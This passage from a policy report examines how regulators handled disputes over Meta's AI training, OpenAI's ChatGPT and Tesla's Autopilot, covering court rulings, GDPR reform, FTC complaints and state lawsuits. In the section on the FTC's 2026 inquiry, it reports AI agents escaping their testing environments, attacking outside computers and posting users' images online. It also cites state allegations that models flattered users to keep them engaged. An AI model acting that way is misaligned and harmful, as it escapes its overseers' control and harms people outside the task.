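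The DPC also influenced the result less directly. The objection form and the removal of identifying details were central to the third step, and Meta had improved both during its talks with the regulator. Without these measures, the judges might well have decided differently. So the court relied heavily on what the DPC had negotiated, and much less on the absence of a ban. The judges could probably have refused the injunction without the May statement, but it is much harder to imagine them doing so if the DPC had declared the training illegal.

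The ruling bears directly on whether a practice can become lawful by becoming common. Meta submitted press releases from large AI companies to show that the industry routinely scraped the web for training data. The judges gave this evidence no weight, writing that possibly abusive habits in an industry do not determine what people can reasonably expect.

But the judges did give weight to Meta's notice of 10 June 2024. They reasoned that because of it, users had to expect that Meta might train AI on anything they posted from 26 June onward, even though Meta had withdrawn the plan. Meta therefore had a stronger legal position for the eleven months of posts made during the pause. The judges found no such expectation for older posts but still let Meta use them.

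The judges acknowledged weaknesses in the safeguards. A person who appears in someone else's post can't object to its use, and nobody can object to the use of posts from the accounts of schools, clubs or companies. Pictures of children may end up in the data because adults post them. They also accepted that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent.

Sensitive data was a harder question. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) reports that the judges held that people who post such information about themselves have made it public. For information about third parties, they decided that the ban on processing sensitive data takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that they were not entirely sure of this. Pesch criticizes the court more generally for letting legitimate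 interest justify the use of sensitive data, which she says the GDPR does not provide for.

The consumer group had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. According to Pesch's sources, the judges called Meta's plan a clear violation at the hearing. A day later they ruled that the law covers only the targeted linking of data about the same person, not combining posts from both networks in one training set. Courts may change their minds after a hearing, but doing so within a day is striking on a question this large.

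The ruling was also only preliminary. Meta had to show that it needed the data, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that this was more likely than not. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, pointed out that the consumer group could still win a full trial, and said noyb was planning a case for the whole EU. Taylor Wessing, which advises companies, warned its readers that the judgment was no "free pass".

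### An applicant who came too late

On 27 June 2025, a month after training began, a Dutch foundation called SOMI asked another German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, to stop it. The court dismissed the application on 12 August without deciding whether the training was lawful. The judges held that SOMI had known about the plan since 14 April and had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent.

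Such rules are sensible because someone who asks for emergency relief should act as though there is an emergency, and the company needs to know its legal position. Pesch replies that the two cases had different subjects, since the Cologne case concerned a future act and the Schleswig-Holstein case one already under way. She adds that Meta's description of its plans kept changing. For example, its privacy policy of 27 May mentioned data from third parties, which the April announcement had not.

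SOMI lost its chance of an urgent remedy by waiting 74 days. The DPC had known about the plan for 14 months when training started, but it faced no equivalent deadline for a decision. EU law lets complainants sue an inactive authority, but that separate case wouldn't have stopped Meta in the meantime.

Pesch's account ends in September 2025, when the DPC was still putting off a decision on whether Meta had broken the law. Her sources expected the DPC to open proceedings no earlier than October, when Meta's report was due. She thought a large fine was possible, given the DPC's earlier penalties for companies such as TikTok. By October, though, Meta would have been training for more than four months.

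### How much the talks achieved

The DPC argues that talking to companies before launch gets people better protection, and in this case it has evidence. Meta waited almost a year, gave users longer notice and fixed its objection form. Even Pesch concedes that Meta's users got more control than those of its rivals. Most users of X found out from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their posts by default, and LinkedIn reportedly started training before it had updated its privacy policy. If the DPC had opened a formal inquiry in March 2024 instead, it might have been unfinished in 2026, with no safeguards in the meantime.

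Meta argues that AI for Europeans should reflect their languages, cultures and history, and that less intrusive sources of data would not work as well. It trained on public posts from adults' accounts and on people's interactions with its AI, and it let users object to both. Freshfields adds that many companies train on personal data without letting anyone object, and that a complete ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible.

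As an alternative to a ban on all personal data, Pesch suggests that companies could first train and test models purely for research, which she believes the GDPR already allows, and use the results to show how much personal information the models leak. Researchers have extracted personal details from several large models, including earlier versions of Llama, but they don't yet know how well the usual countermeasures work. In her view, the DPC and the court let Meta proceed before anyone had the information needed for the balancing test.

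She also found that the objection form does less than many users probably assume. Meta explained in September 2025 that it may still train on information about people who have objected if that information appears in someone else's public posts. Private messages are excluded from the training data unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI.

The DPC therefore seems right that its talks won real improvements, but these don't seem to have answered the legal question, as its critics point out. The DPC could have secured a better objection form and still ruled, a few months later, on whether an objection form is enough.

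### A new article in the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and AI. One part, on the AI Act, became law in July 2026. Another would add Article 88c, on AI, to the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article would recognize developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and people would have an unconditional right to object.

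The article was nearly dropped. The two European data protection bodies supported it in February 2026, provided the law included safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). But the member states rejected it outright in a compromise text of 15 April, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

A further draft of 21 May again left out Article 88c, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported that the same draft had new wording under which AI could rely on legitimate interest. Both reports can be true if the drafters moved a softer version of the idea elsewhere in the text. Denmark regarded the article as gone, complaining in the Council of the EU's *Comments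 on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without it, it was hard to see any real simplification for AI.

Ireland then took over the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate. By September it had circulated a draft that restored the article as Article 88bis, as noyb's *KI* (2026) revealed from leaked documents. Germany had asked for more, including limits on people's rights to information and correction. On 21 October the member states adopted a common position that includes the article.

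According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the text would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would remain because it is part of that ground, and the right to object would apply whichever legal ground a company used. The training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

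noyb reads the article very differently. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they used data for AI, and Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". This probably overstates what the article does. If it refers to the existing ground, the existing test normally comes with it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also describes the old legal basis as staying in place, though he considers it shaky.

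noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. The Council's text refers to rights and duties that companies already have, so it adds little. The ordinary right to object also has exceptions, which makes it weaker than the unconditional right in the Commission's proposal. And although the article mainly confirms the first step of the test, which the Board accepted in 2024, judges may take it as a hint about the third. A court that has just read that EU law expressly contemplates AI training on this ground will probably be slower to find that users' interests outweigh it.

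None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission, so any line could still change. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but their votes are weak evidence of the AI article's prospects. Germany objected mainly that the package protects trade secrets too weakly, and noyb counts Germany among the article's supporters. Even if the article passes, a complaint about training in 2025 would normally fall under the law in force at the time.

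### The four links in this case

Meta's training did grow from nothing to a running operation while its legality was undecided, but the first link explains little here. Other companies were already training on personal data, some with less warning to users, before noyb complained about Meta. The regulator's involvement slowed Meta down but didn't stop it from training until someone had decided whether the training was legal.

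The evidence on the second link is mixed. Meta can't easily remove personal data from a finished model, so an order in 2026 would undo less than one in May 2025 would have. But companies replace their models often, and Meta could leave the disputed posts out of the next one. Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knows how much those posts improve Llama. If they improve it only slightly, Meta could stop using them without losing much. The legal change was clearer. By August it was too late to get an urgent injunction, which left opponents with slower and more expensive routes.

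The third link is unusually well documented. American and European courts give official silence little legal weight, but readers gave the DPC's statement a good deal. Facultas (2025), an Austrian legal publisher, reported that the Irish authority considered Meta's approach lawful. The *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025) of the German law firm Loschelder reported that the Cologne ruling agreed with the DPC's assessment. Pesch herself, in her timeline, summarizes the statement as saying that Meta could lawfully train if it took certain measures. The DPC had not said this. It had published a list of improvements without a ruling, which is apparently even easier to mistake for approval than silence is.

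Hamburg's retreat suggests how one authority's caution can become another's reason for not acting. The commissioner had serious doubts and an emergency procedure under way, but he dropped it for the sake of a consistent European position. But the DPC had taken no position on legality and had only decided not to intervene. The commissioner also had a preliminary judgment from Cologne to consider, and because that was a real decision, his retreat can't count as a response to regulatory silence alone.

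On the fourth link, the Council's article would ratify a practice that companies had already adopted. Cornelißen notes that AI providers often rely on legitimate interest today and that the new rule would give this disputed practice a firm legal basis. Most of the evidence suggests that a wider push for competitiveness, rather than the practice itself, led to the proposal. The same package would change the rules on cookies and data breaches, which have nothing to do with Meta's training. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package's backers promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. An Irish minister said it would "boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). noyb disputes that reasoning because few European companies have as much data or capital as the American ones.

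The timing also counts against entrenchment as a simple explanation. Meta had been training for almost a year when the member states dropped the article in April 2026, so the existing practice did not force them to keep it. Between then and October, the most visible change was that Ireland, where many of the large technology companies have their European headquarters, took charge of the drafting.

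The undecided complaints may still have helped the case for a new law. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents start-ups, complained about the "absence of a clear legal basis" for AI training. *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, backed Article 88c as a step toward legal certainty. Both could make that argument partly because no regulator had ruled on the biggest case. Companies would have had less need for a new law if the DPC had formally cleared Meta in 2025, though they would probably have lobbied even harder for one if it had prohibited the training.

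## Two American cases left open for years: ChatGPT and Tesla's driver assistance

The Irish regulator never ruled on Meta's AI training, but it did publish a statement about what Meta had changed. In the United States, the FTC has disclosed much less about two complaints it received. Two consumer groups complained in 2018 about "Autopilot", Tesla's driver-assistance software, and a research group complained in 2023 about the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both products stayed on sale and gained users while the FTC published no decision. Officials eventually acted, although in Tesla's case they worked for other agencies.

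### What the complainants wanted from the FTC

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research group in Washington, filed its complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI*, on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. CAIDP requested an investigation, a halt to further commercial releases of GPT-4, and "necessary guardrails" for consumers and businesses.

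Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own published system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes about marginalized groups and that its safeguards were "limited and remain brittle". CAIDP argued that selling the model anyway, without an independent assessment, was unfair and deceptive. The group also quoted a senator's warning about children. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl had got My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to suggest how she could lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

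The case would have been hard to win. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. CAIDP relied partly on international AI principles that the United States had endorsed, but the Act lets the FTC use such policies only as supporting evidence. OpenAI's candor about the risks also made deception harder to show. If the FTC had ruled in the spring of 2023, it might well have rejected the complaint. A quick halt was even less likely, because the FTC generally needs a court order to stop a company's sales during an investigation.

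CAIDP sent the FTC more evidence on 10 July 2023. Three days later the Washington Post published a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony, that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. Hamilton's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (2023) reports that the demand ran to 20 pages and covered OpenAI's technology, customers, privacy safeguards and data security. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), adds that the FTC was also looking at harm to people's reputations, which a chatbot can cause by making up false claims about them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the leak, promised to cooperate and said he was confident the company followed the law. The FTC declined to comment.

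CAIDP (2023) took the demand as a sign that the FTC was pursuing the group's complaint, since the two covered many of the same issues. That is plausible, but the FTC never confirmed a connection. A CAIDP representative had earlier told the FTC that the group had not even received an acknowledgment. In November 2023 CAIDP filed another 37 pages describing enforcement in other countries and new problems with ChatGPT, and again asked for an order.

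On 29 October 2024, EPIC, the group that had sued the FTC over its Google settlement, filed its own complaint about OpenAI, *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). In its complaint 19 months earlier, CAIDP had mainly wanted to stop future releases. EPIC wanted the FTC to make OpenAI delete improperly obtained data and the models built from it, obtain people's informed consent, and keep testing its products for risks. By then OpenAI was selling access to its models to millions of outside developers, including financial and real estate companies that built them into their own services. An order to delete a model would have disrupted those businesses as well as OpenAI.

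### What happened to the 2023 inquiry

The FTC has not announced an outcome. It can end an investigation without telling the public, so the inquiry may have closed in 2024, or staff may never have finished it.

In *FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, Wayne (2025) requested the investigative file and any final reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. *Closed FOIA Requests* (FTC, 2025), a log from December, lists the request as closed and cites a personal privacy exemption and "non responsive" records.

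Unlike some other entries in the log, Wayne's does not cite the exemption for records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings. This might suggest that the inquiry was no longer active. But Wayne had asked about an investigation into "anticompetitive practices", while the 2023 demand concerned consumer protection. The FTC had separately studied AI companies' investments and partnerships in 2024, so its staff may have looked in a different file.

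A change of government made the FTC's OpenAI inquiry less likely to reach an outcome. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review every investigation begun under President Biden, to make sure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". That included the OpenAI inquiry, but nobody has said what the review concluded about it.

The plan also told the FTC to reconsider its final orders, and the result is public. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the reviews contained invented details and that some subscribers had generated thousands of them. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review service, and the FTC made the order final in December 2024. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly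 burdened AI innovation.

The White House may not have been the main cause of the reversal. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC by 2025, had voted against the Rytr case as an ordinary commissioner in 2024. He argued that a tool with honest uses doesn't become illegal because some customers could write fake reviews with it. The commissioners who had outvoted him were no longer on the commission when it reversed course.

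The Rytr case shows that a formal decision may not settle a matter for long. The FTC's order against the small company survived for a year. If the FTC had won a similar order against OpenAI in 2024, the new commissioners could have reopened that too, but it would have been harder to do quietly because they would have had to publish their reasons, as they did for Rytr.

The FTC was still examining chatbots in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. It issued the orders under its power to study industries, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

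### ChatGPT's growth beside the file

The first figure below is an estimate by the bank UBS for January 2023, and the rest are OpenAI's own. The UBS figure counts monthly users and the others count weekly users, so it isn't directly comparable with them.

| Date | What happened at the FTC | Users of ChatGPT at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CAIDP complains | 100 million a month |
| November 2023 | CAIDP files its second supplement | 100 million a week |
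| October 2024 | EPIC complains | 250 million a week |
| July 2025 | The White House tells the FTC to review old investigations | 700 million a week |
| September 2025 | The FTC begins its study of companion chatbots | 800 million a week |
| September 2026 | The FTC confirms a new inquiry | 900 million a week (February 2026) |

Weekly use of ChatGPT grew ninefold between November 2023 and February 2026. The FTC's silence probably had little to do with it. People wanted chatbots, and the FTC at most failed to slow their spread. Most users had probably never heard of the complaint, and rival products also spread quickly. Google said its Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million that October.

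In April 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4, the model in CAIDP's complaint, from ChatGPT after replacing it with newer models. An order that covered only GPT-4 would therefore have become irrelevant. But the practice behind the complaint continued, with companies training models on web data, deciding for themselves whether the models are safe enough, and releasing them. A ruling has to cover that practice if it is to outlast a single model.

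### The FTC's new inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), the agency had opened the inquiry that summer, so the public didn't know about this one for some months either. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say more.

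The inquiry followed several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their testing environments and attacked other organizations' computers. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites at least 53 times. The agents found the images in training data, which included what people had typed or uploaded to ChatGPT (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls the inquiry the first major American regulatory action after the incidents. The day before the FTC confirmed it, technology executives had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

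On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), which relies on a person familiar with the matter, describes each as more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it planned to make top executives testify.

As in 2023, the FTC was asking how OpenAI handles personal data and whether it had misled consumers. But the 2023 demand came from worries about a chatbot's false statements and data protection, while the new one came mostly from agents that broke into computers. The FTC hasn't said whether its staff reopened the old file or started a new one. CAIDP's complaint might have had no influence on the second inquiry.

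So far the inquiry has produced only requests for paperwork. It could lead to a lawsuit or a settlement, but the 2023 inquiry began with the same kind of demand and nothing public came of it. The main reason to expect a different result is political. Ferguson, who had helped to undo the Rytr order, was now co-chair of a White House task force on AI, and the administration wanted to look firm after the incidents, though that motive might fade if they stop.

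### States that did not wait

American states have their own consumer protection laws, which their attorneys general can enforce without the FTC's permission. Florida opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026 and filed a civil suit against the company and Altman on 1 June. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings, and offered instructions to children considering suicide. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from calling the product safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent.

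Later in June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* (2026) describes the subpoena as apparently meant to gather information, with no formal accusation. It arrived days after OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially to go public, when an unresolved legal risk is especially unwelcome.

Eight more states sued on 14 October, the same day the FTC sent its demands. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyzed the complaints, which the states filed separately but with shared lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making its models flatter users to keep them engaged. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of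 autonomous agents. With Florida's case, courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims.

None of these allegations has been tried in court yet. But the charge that OpenAI sold a product as safer than it was resembles the deception claim in CAIDP's 2023 complaint, which also raised concerns about children, as the states did. One could argue that the FTC therefore had enough warning to act early, but the evidence in 2023 was much thinner. CAIDP's most disturbing example came from researchers' test of a Snapchat product, while the states could point to real users who had been harmed.

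The states also had a better reason to sue in 2026 than in 2023. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media. State lawyers reused parts of that case against OpenAI. The years of waiting had some benefit, because the states had learned from another industry which claims could succeed.

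OpenAI did change its product during this period. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. That was two months after Florida's suit and the 42-state subpoena, which suggests that state pressure had some effect. But OpenAI had already launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it, and by autumn 2026 it faced dozens of private suits. The Next Web (2026) reports that when OpenAI defended its protections for minors in June, it didn't say when it had introduced them. Outsiders therefore can't easily match each safeguard to the lawsuit or inquiry that prompted it.

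### Tesla's "Autopilot" and its first inquiry

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. The software keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Since 2016, Tesla has also sold a more ambitious package called "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD), which can now also steer through city streets and turn at junctions. It too requires constant supervision.

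NHTSA, the federal car safety agency, opened its first inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in June 2016, after a Model S using the system drove into the side of a truck in Florida and the car's driver died. The inquiry covered about 43,800 cars. NHTSA closed it in January 2017, after 205 days, without identifying a defect. The agency wrote in its closing report that ending the inquiry did not mean it had found the cars free of defects.

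Tesla nevertheless cited the report as an endorsement. The report included a calculation that crashes had fallen by almost 40% in cars that received Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot. After another driver died in California in March 2018, Tesla wrote on its blog that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. NHTSA replied that it had not assessed how effective the software was. Independent statisticians later obtained the data and found that the calculation depended on cars with missing mileage records.

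This case was closed, so it doesn't meet the definition of a non-decision, but it shows how a company can use an official document with a narrow conclusion to make a broad claim of safety. Similarly, readers of the Irish regulator's statement on Meta mistook a list of improvements for a ruling.

### The complaint about the name

On 23 May 2018 two American groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, asked the FTC to investigate Tesla's advertising. They argued that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's other marketing led reasonable buyers to think the car could drive itself. One example was a promotional video that opened with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The groups linked the marketing to two deaths.

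The complaint was in some ways simpler than CAIDP's, because the FTC has decided cases about misleading product names for a century and wouldn't have needed to test any software. It could have commissioned a survey of what buyers understood by "Autopilot" and compared the answers with the owner's manual. The groups wrote again in 2019, and two senators asked for an investigation in August 2021. The FTC has never announced a case about the name. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, the groups had almost no chance of getting a court to order one.

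Meanwhile, Tesla put the software in more cars. Autopilot cost extra at the time of the complaint, but in April 2019 Tesla made it standard on new cars, so buyers got it whether or not they wanted it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took up the same question. It licenses car manufacturers and dealers and can suspend a license over misleading advertising. The DMV began its inquiry in May 2021 and filed accusations on 28 July 2022. It objected to the two product names and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat.

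Tesla's December 2023 defense is probably the clearest example of a company treating official silence as permission. Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 without objecting, and that the company had relied on the agency's "implicit approval". It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech.

The argument failed. An administrative judge heard the case over several days in July 2025, concluded that Tesla's marketing was misleading, and proposed suspending the company's California manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing license suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or risk suspension of its dealer license. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward in the case to report a problem, and that sales in California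 would continue.

In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Tesla had renamed the more advanced package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024, while the case was pending. The ruling came more than seven and a half years after the complaint to the FTC and four and a half years after the DMV started its own inquiry.

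### Federal investigations and recalls

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, such as parked fire engines. The preliminary evaluation took 299 days, and the engineering analysis then took 687. Both ran far over the agency's own time limits, like most of the investigations in the Inspector General's audit.

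The table lists the main official steps with the number of cars. NHTSA and Tesla counted the cars in each investigation or recall, and the 2018 figure is the sum of Tesla's reported deliveries.

| Date | Official step | Cars | State of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | NHTSA opens its first inquiry | 43,800 | Autopilot is eight months old and an optional extra |
| May 2018 | Two groups complain to the FTC | Just over 300,000 sold worldwide | Buyers can pay for FSD, but it does nothing extra yet |
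| August 2021 | NHTSA opens its inquiry into emergency-scene crashes | 765,000 | Autopilot is standard, and a small group tests FSD on city streets |
| July 2022 | California's DMV files its accusations | 830,000 in NHTSA's inquiry | More than 100,000 drivers have the FSD test version |
| February 2023 | Tesla recalls cars with the FSD test version | 363,000 | Any North American buyer of FSD can use it |
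| December 2023 | Tesla recalls cars with Autosteer | 2.03 million | Autosteer is on nearly every Tesla in the country |
| October 2024 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility | 2.4 million | Tesla has added "(Supervised)" to the name |
| October 2025 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into FSD and traffic violations | 2.88 million | Tesla is also testing a driverless taxi service |

The December 2023 recall covered more than two and a half times as many cars as the investigation that led to it initially did. The affected group grew by that much, but the counts don't trace the growth of a single product because they refer to different models and features.

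Tesla carried out these recalls by sending new software to the cars, without the garage visit a recall usually requires. The December 2023 update made Autosteer's warnings more prominent and added checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could temporarily lose access to the feature. Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis but made the changes anyway.

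NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have contributed. In its closing report, it also criticized the name Autopilot, which it thought suggested that drivers were not in control. On the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars had crashed after receiving the update. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

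NHTSA acted faster on narrower problems. One version of FSD let cars roll through stop signs. NHTSA raised this with Tesla in January 2022, and within weeks Tesla agreed to disable the function in about 54,000 cars. This problem was easier to resolve because traffic law plainly forbids rolling through a stop sign and Tesla had deliberately programmed the behavior. It is much harder to judge whether a warning system does enough to keep a bored driver alert, and NHTSA had no specific standard for that.

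The two newer inquiries concern FSD. NHTSA opened one in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened the other a year later after 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that drove through red lights or into the wrong lane. By then Tesla had rebuilt much of FSD around a single neural network, so investigators' findings about the earlier software were of limited use. Updates every few weeks let a company fix faults quickly, but they also make a two-year investigation partly obsolete.

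### What the late action changed

The only direct effect of California's ruling was a name change. A driver whose car had Autosteer in November 2025 still had it in March 2026. The name change could still matter for safety, since the DMV's whole case was that drivers trust a system called "Autopilot" too much. But owners who had known the system by that name for years were unlikely to forget it when Tesla changed its website.

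In January 2026 Tesla also dropped Autosteer from the standard equipment of new cars in the United States and Canada, leaving only cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Customers who wanted the car to steer itself would have to pay for FSD. Tesla removed the Autopilot product a few weeks after losing a case about its name, so the ruling may have contributed. But Tesla also had a strong commercial motive, because it wanted more paying FSD subscribers. If the ruling did contribute, an order against a misleading name helped move drivers toward a more ambitious system that NHTSA was already investigating.

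The 2023 recall changed the product modestly, but no official made Tesla limit Autosteer to the motorways it was mainly designed for. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal body that investigates accidents but can't issue orders, had recommended that restriction in 2017.

OpenAI's case is at an earlier stage. The FTC has asked for documents, and the state courts have yet to rule. Protections for teenagers are the only thing officials have sought from OpenAI that is visible in ChatGPT, and private lawsuits may explain them equally well.

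### How the cases fit the four links

Both cases show the first link, growth in use while the file is open, but neither shows that the open file caused the growth. Tesla's figures mostly follow its car sales, and it could have made Autopilot standard with or without a pending complaint. An early order about the name would arguably have come when fewer drivers had a mistaken idea of what their cars could do. By 2023 about 2 million affected cars were in the country, and a software update could not correct any mistaken ideas their drivers had already formed.

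On the second link, the Tesla case is evidence against entrenchment. Tesla could change 2 million cars remotely, and giving up a product name would cost even less. The cost per car was probably no higher in 2023 than in 2018. Long proceedings and Tesla's resistance delayed the change. ChatGPT is a more likely example of entrenchment because other businesses have built OpenAI's models into their services. But many of them could now switch to a rival's model, which was much harder in early 2023, when few models came close to GPT-4.

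Tesla's case is strong evidence that a company will use a regulator's silence as an argument, though the argument failed before the DMV. There is no comparable record for OpenAI. Altman said in 2023 that the company followed the law, but he didn't cite the FTC's inaction as proof. Many attorneys general investigated or sued, so they evidently did not take that inaction as permission.

The fourth link, ratification, is mostly missing. While the DMV's case was pending, California's legislature tightened the rules with a law that forbids companies from giving partial driving automation a name that would make a reasonable person think it was fully autonomous. The law took effect in January 2023. The 2025 federal instruction to the FTC pointed toward more permission for AI companies, but it gave no particular product legal protection, and a year later the FTC was investigating the industry again.

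Tesla's rivals have adopted its kind of technology much more widely than its disputed naming. Other carmakers now sell systems that steer and brake under supervision, so such products have become ordinary. Although the FTC took no action against the name Autopilot, most rivals chose more cautious names, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist comes closer to Tesla's.

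Two cases can't establish how often any of this happens, and these two are atypical. OpenAI and Tesla are among the most closely watched companies in the world. Journalists report their crashes and leaked documents, and attorneys general gain publicity by suing them. An applicant-screening program used by a few hundred employers would be unlikely to attract a subpoena from 42 states. The cases are also memorable partly because officials returned to them. Complaints that agencies ignored for good leave little to write about, so a history based on well-known disputes will make revived complaints look more common than they are. Neither case shows what a prompt decision would have achieved. An FTC order about "Autopilot" in 2019 might have changed drivers' habits, or Tesla might have fought it in court for six years.

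### Why officials came back

A non-decision need not be permanent, but officials' renewed interest had little to do with how long the complaints had waited. NHTSA acted in 2021 after cars had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles. The FTC acted in 2026 after AI agents had attacked other organizations' computers, and the states cited users who had died or killed others. In each case the harm was so sudden and visible that doing nothing would have embarrassed officials.

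Less visible harms may never have that effect. CAIDP's 2023 complaint listed bias first among its charges and quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes. A biased answer causes no physical damage, and the person it affects may never see it. Three and a half years later, the FTC was asking about hacked computers and the states about endangered children, but bias was not a main charge in any of the reported actions.

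## Cases in which someone did decide

This section looks at AI disputes in which somebody did act, to see whether the products fared differently. That is the closest substitute for rerunning the disputes over ChatGPT and Tesla with a faster FTC. In some cases a regulator acted within days. In others the regulator's orders had no effect, the company backed down without a ruling, or private parties sued before a regulator acted.

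### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an interim order requiring OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users' access to ChatGPT.

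In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and on 28 April OpenAI restored the service. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It had also created a form that let Europeans, including those in countries whose authorities had ordered nothing, object to the use of their data in training.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block's effects using the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also increased their use of tools that bypass internet blocks. The order came only four months after ChatGPT's public release, but some users already preferred evading the block to going without ChatGPT.

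The Garante did not announce a fine until December 2024, when it set a penalty of €15 million, partly for training without a proper legal basis and for inadequate age checks. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The Garante had also passed its remaining questions to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI had since set up its European base in Dublin. The original order changed the product within a month, but the slower decision about whether the training had been lawful left no penalty in force. In 2026 ChatGPT is as available in Italy as it is in France or Spain.

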